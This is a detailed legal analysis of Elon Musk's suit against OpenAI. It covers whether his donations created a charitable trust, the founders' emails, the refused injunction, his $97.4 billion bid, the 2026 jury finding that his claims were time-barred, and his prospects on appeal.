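A charity that receives a general gift must still use it in keeping with its charter. OpenAI accepted this and cited *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford* (2023), in which Connecticut's highest court said that this limit applies to all charitable gifts. It also cited a 1953 California decision, *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, which treats everything a charitable corporation owns as if it were held in trust for the purposes in its articles. So if Musk's gifts were general, OpenAI still had duties, but he could not use the Restatement's rule on settlors to enforce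 them. Enforcing them would mainly be the Attorney General's job.

OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were general because the only restrictions his lawyers could identify were commitments OpenAI had already made to everyone, in its certificate of incorporation and its public charter. Musk replied that he had attached his own terms, requiring OpenAI to be open source and to remain a nonprofit.

Gonzalez Rogers thought a gift could create a trust even if the donor's purpose was the same as the charity's. She pointed out that medical research is part of a research hospital's ordinary work, yet a gift to the hospital for research still creates a trust. She thought the same of a gift made on the condition that a nonprofit, open-source organization remain nonprofit and open-source.

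The hospital comparison is only partly convincing. A hospital also treats patients and maintains buildings, so a gift for research prevents it from spending the money on those things. It is less clear what Musk's terms ruled out. The condition on open source may have been narrower than the qualified promise of openness in OpenAI's certificate. A firm duty to publish would go further than that promise, and was probably Musk's best argument for a specific purpose. The condition on nonprofit status is harder to fit into the Restatement's scheme because it concerns the recipient's form more than the use of the money. The rent payments did have a narrow use, but Musk was not complaining that OpenAI had failed to spend them on rent.

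His lawyers also argued that the Restatement's comment on general gifts applied to donors from the public and not to a charity's founders. The judge called the argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it.

### The evidence of conditions

Musk and OpenAI never signed a gift agreement. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that, apart from emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". These were the most relevant emails:

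| Date | What the founders wrote |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman outlined his plans, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world". Musk replied: "Agree on all." |
| March 2016 | Brockman described the organization's altruistic aims. Musk replied: "Sounds good." |
| April 2016 | Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. |
| August 2017 | Zilis passed on a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed. Musk told her to encourage them to "go start a company". |
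| September 2017 | Musk told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" |

The September 2017 exchange comes closest to a condition, but according to OpenAI, Musk had stopped his quarterly payments the month before. A donor cannot normally attach new terms to money he has already given, so the exchange could matter only for later payments, which were mostly rent. Altman's reply was also not quite the firm commitment Musk had demanded. The 2015 and 2016 emails are better timed, since Musk wrote them before or during his main gifts, but in them he mostly agrees with a general aim. In another email from February 2016, about competing with Google's DeepMind, he wrote that whatever it took to hire the best people was fine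 by him, which does not sound like a donor restricting how a charity may spend his money.

Other people's writing gave Musk some support. In November 2017 Brockman noted privately that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]". In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing". Both men evidently understood what Musk or other donors had hoped for, but neither described a term that Musk had set and OpenAI had accepted.

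OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, which was evidence against a trust. But under the tax authority's instructions, a restriction counts only if it is more specific than the purposes in the charity's articles, so a gift for open, nonprofit AI research might not have counted as restricted anyway. OpenAI said that Musk had access to these filings and did not object. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption also did not mention any agreement with him.

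Musk had also considered a for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned him about emails from before the founding in which he discussed whether an ordinary company would be better, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority stake and appoint four of twelve directors, Bloomberg reported from the trial. Musk testified that his majority was meant to shrink quickly as investors joined. He also said a for-profit subsidiary was compatible with the mission, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. That position is coherent, but it weakens the alleged condition on his gifts. If OpenAI could have a for-profit subsidiary, creating one in 2019 did not alone break Musk's terms, and his case had to rest on how large and dominant the business became.

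The case went to trial because Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached the two terms to his gifts. On a motion for summary judgment, a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party opposing the motion and may not decide who is telling the truth. Musk had testified in his deposition that he attached the terms, and the emails made that at least possible. The filings and the lack of a document supported OpenAI, but they did not settle what the founders had said to each other.

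The April and May 2026 trial did little to strengthen Musk's account. He told the jury that Altman had reassured him in conversation and in writing that OpenAI was committed to being open source and a charity. Courthouse News reported his testimony that he stopped paying the rent in 2020 because he no longer trusted Altman after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model. According to Quartz (2026), he also testified that he had meant his donations purely for a charitable purpose, but that would be equally true of a general gift.

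*Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Altman and Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, testified that they did not recall Musk attaching special conditions to his donations. Teller's testimony probably hurt Musk more, because Teller had worked for Musk, while Altman had an obvious interest in saying so. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments violated any special terms. This is weaker evidence, since a donor who believed he had a deal with OpenAI might not think to raise it with an investor.

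In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said Musk had come "nowhere close" to proving that his donations came with "specific strings attached", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). She told the jurors that no document and no other witness supported him. Her claim about the documents was too strong, given the September 2017 emails, but her claim about the witnesses was fair for those who were asked about conditions. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the $38 million had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology or put safety first as its founding charter required. Because Molo relied on the charter, his argument came close to OpenAI's own description of the gifts as donations for the purposes it had announced to everyone.

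According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing, so they did not have to choose between these accounts.

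## If Musk was allowed to sue, why did he lose?

Musk lost because he sued too late. On May 18, 2026, a jury found that he had missed the deadlines for his claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. Standing allowed him to bring those claims, but he still had to file them on time and prove them. In March 2025, the judge had already found his proof too weak to justify stopping OpenAI's conversion before trial.

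### The injunction

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show that he will probably win, that he will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction (usually harm that money cannot later repair), that the balance of fairness favours him, and that the injunction would serve the public. Federal courts in California accept "serious questions" about the merits instead of probable success if the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff and he meets the other requirements.

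Musk, Zilis and xAI made four requests, all of which Gonzalez Rogers refused in the March 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California:

- **Investors.** They wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to stop discouraging investors from funding competitors. Musk had no standing because any injury was xAI's, and xAI offered little beyond news articles and second-hand statements.
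- **Shared directors.** They wanted to bar overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft. The two people they complained about had left their OpenAI roles before the plaintiffs raised the claim, so no plaintiff had standing.
- **Conversion.** Musk wanted to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit or transferring important assets, on the ground that this would breach a charitable trust.
- **Self-dealing.** Musk and Zilis wanted to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Neither had standing.

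The trust claim came closest. Gonzalez Rogers called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had sought Musk's money on the terms he alleged. But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough.

The rest of the test depended on whether a trust existed. If it did, the judge wrote, the equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had renounced any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves. Whether a trust existed was a toss-up, which sounds like a serious question, so Musk had a fair argument under the looser version of the test. The judge quoted that version but did not explain why he failed it. Instead, she offered a trial on the trust claim in autumn 2025, but it did not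 begin until spring 2026. By then OpenAI had completed its restructuring with the agreement of two attorneys general.

The judge's doubt was about whether the founders' dealings had created a trust, as Fortune (2025) reported. She found Musk's standing "sufficient" for that motion and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of it. Some commentators nevertheless took the toss-up to be about standing. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, discussed the missing gift agreement under the heading "Does Musk have standing?", and *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* describes the podcaster Rob Wiblin framing the issue the same way. The two questions are easy to confuse because nobody can be the settlor of a trust that does not exist. The difference matters because the Attorney General could have cured a defect in standing by joining the suit, but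 he could not have supplied missing evidence of Musk's terms.

### The $97.4 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, the week after the injunction hearing, Musk's lawyer wrote to OpenAI's board on behalf of "a consortium of buyers", offering $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* describes the buyers as for-profit investors whom Musk had brought together. According to The Verge's *Openai countersues elon musk*, Musk said it was time for OpenAI to become an "open-source, safety-focused force for good" again. The board unanimously rejected the offer.

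OpenAI took the letter to the judge three days after Musk's lawyer sent it. Its lawyers argued that Musk could not claim OpenAI's assets had to stay where they were and then make an exception for himself. Musk's side replied that the letter was "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction. In footnote 10 of her order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that she did not need to consider the bid because Musk had failed to meet his burden anyway, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". She did not say why, but presumably someone who names a price for the assets has trouble arguing that money could not make up for their loss.

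OpenAI's charge of inconsistency was partly fair, because Musk had asked the court to forbid any transfer of important assets while he was offering to buy all of them. But a sale at full price would have given the nonprofit money to spend on its mission, whereas he accused Altman and Brockman of taking the benefit for themselves. The bid had no effect on his standing in court, but it hurt him more outside court by contributing to the Attorney General's suspicion that he wanted the assets for his own use.

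OpenAI countersued in April 2025. It called the offer a "sham bid" intended to create a media frenzy and alleged that the press learned of it before the board did, Reuters reported. Its counterclaims were for unfair competition and interference with business relationships it expected to form. In August, Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Her ruling meant only that OpenAI had alleged enough to go forward; it did not decide whether the bid was a sham. OpenAI wanted the counterclaims included in the early trial, but the judge left them for a later phase along with Musk's antitrust claims. They were still unresolved when the trial ended.

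### What went to trial

In January 2026, the judge allowed four of Musk's claims against OpenAI and its founders to proceed, along with one against Microsoft. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before jury selection began on April 27 (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach of trust.

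Musk also changed what he was asking for. In January, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the only remedy he named was for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion in disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains. In April he proposed that any money go to OpenAI's charity instead. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. Piedmont Exedra puts the final sum he sought at $134 billion, while Fortune (2026) puts it at $150 billion.

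OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). Its complaint about the timing had some merit, since the trial was only weeks away. But the new request suited the claim much better than the old one. Enforcing a charitable trust is meant to protect the charity's property, whereas the January proposal would have required the charity to pay a large sum to its own donor.

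Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase. The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses in the liability phase. The jury was advisory, so the final decision was hers. She began hearing the remedies phase on the day the jury started to deliberate.

### When did Musk know?

A statute of limitations is a deadline for suing. In California the period often starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong, or has reason to discover it, which may be well after it happened. A plaintiff who knows enough to investigate therefore cannot wait until he is certain. The American Bazaar reported the cut-off date for each of Musk's three claims. The dates differed because the unjust enrichment claim had a shorter limit and because Musk did not add Microsoft to the suit until November 2024.

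| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Too late if he knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | Three years | November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

OpenAI had evidence from well before all of these dates, much of it in the January 2026 order on FindLaw. Musk testified in his deposition that he began to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled". On August 31, 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP, the for-profit subsidiary. Musk did not reply to these, or to a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. But when the news came out five days later, he asked Altman to make clear that he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI", so he knew by then that a for-profit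 arm existed.

The evidence from September 2020 is harder for Musk to explain. After Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment to OpenAI that month and says he had lost trust in Altman by then.

Musk said he had suspicions but did not know the full story until 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. According to the Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was not complete until that deal removed the caps on investors' profits, or at least that he did not know about it until then. According to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*, he testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances, and that thinking someone might steal your car is different from the car being stolen.

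Some evidence supported this account. In March 2019 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had arranged the subsidiary so that investors "should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or told him that the nonprofit had transferred substantially all its assets. Brockman's private notes also suggest that the reassurances were not entirely sincere. In November 2017 he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". In January 2026 the judge decided that the dispute over what Musk knew, which bore on the time limits for the fraud and unjust enrichment claims, should go to trial.

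But hidden details help a plaintiff only if what he already knew gave him no reason to ask about them. By September 2020, Musk knew that OpenAI had a for-profit arm with outside investors and that Microsoft had exclusive rights to one of its leading models. As a co-founder, he could also have asked for the terms.

His timing problem was worst for the open-source condition, which was his best argument for a trust, because he had already complained about OpenAI's lack of openness in 2020. He could better explain his delay over the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, since he could say that a small, capped subsidiary was acceptable and that the business outgrew it later. He still had to persuade the jury that nothing before August 2021 had put him on notice.

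The defendants also made an argument that depended less on Musk's state of mind. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they said his claims arose from donations that OpenAI had already spent years before the cut-off. On that view, whatever OpenAI did with Microsoft's billions in 2023 was not a misuse of Musk's $38 million. This is less persuasive if his gifts paid for technology that the nonprofit later transferred to the business, because he could then trace the harm to assets that still existed after the money was spent. But the nonprofit made that transfer after creating the subsidiary in 2019, so the argument again depends on when he should have found out.

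Musk also would not have gained much by continuing the state suit he filed in February 2024 and withdrew that June. A three-year limit on that suit would have reached back only to February 2021, five months after his posts about Microsoft.

### The verdict

According to Gold and Delouya of CNN, the nine jurors deliberated for about 90 minutes and unanimously found that Musk had brought his trust and unjust enrichment claims too late. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's findings as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view and that she had been ready to dismiss on the spot. She also ended the remedies phase.

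Musk complained on X that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had decided the merits. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) confirms that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises or whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. But the deadline had a purpose. Deadlines protect defendants from having to answer for old conversations after memories have faded, and this case depended heavily on what a few people had said in 2015 and 2017. OpenAI's investors and employees had also spent years relying on the structure he wanted to undo.

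### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, though the reports from May 2026 describe only a plan to do so. A party can normally appeal only once the trial court has dealt with every claim, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask the judge to let an appeal on the trust claim go ahead before those claims were resolved, according to Piedmont Exedra.

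Musk's other claims could still lead to a second trial. They include allegations of antitrust violations, unfair competition and false advertising, and none requires a donor to have standing to enforce a trust. On the day of the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry", which Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, took as a bad sign for the antitrust claims. But by July 10 Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider them, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026).

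If an appeal on the trust claim goes ahead, Musk will have a hard time overturning the finding about what he knew. Appeals courts defer to findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said this would make an appeal difficult, DIGIT reported. His lawyer Marc Toberoff replied that the ruling had "major legal components as well". Musk might argue, for example, that the judge applied the wrong legal test for when a breach is complete, or that the 2023 deal was a new breach with its own deadline. The Ninth Circuit would decide such legal questions afresh.

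An appeal could also put Musk's trial-court win on standing at risk. A federal court cannot decide a claim unless the plaintiff has Article III standing, so the appeals judges would have to check whether he had suffered an injury of his own, even if OpenAI did not raise the point. His use of donor-advised funds and a fiscal sponsor would matter again. If the judges found no injury, they would have to order the claim dismissed without deciding whether he had sued in time.

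The judges would have more freedom in deciding whether California law lets a settlor sue. OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing that it does not, because a party that won in the trial court may rely on any argument it made there that would support the same result. The Ninth Circuit could accept the argument, ask the Supreme Court of California to settle the question, or uphold the ruling on the deadline without deciding it. If Musk persuaded the court that he had sued in time, and he kept his standing, he would still need a new trial to prove that his gifts had created a trust and that OpenAI had broken it.
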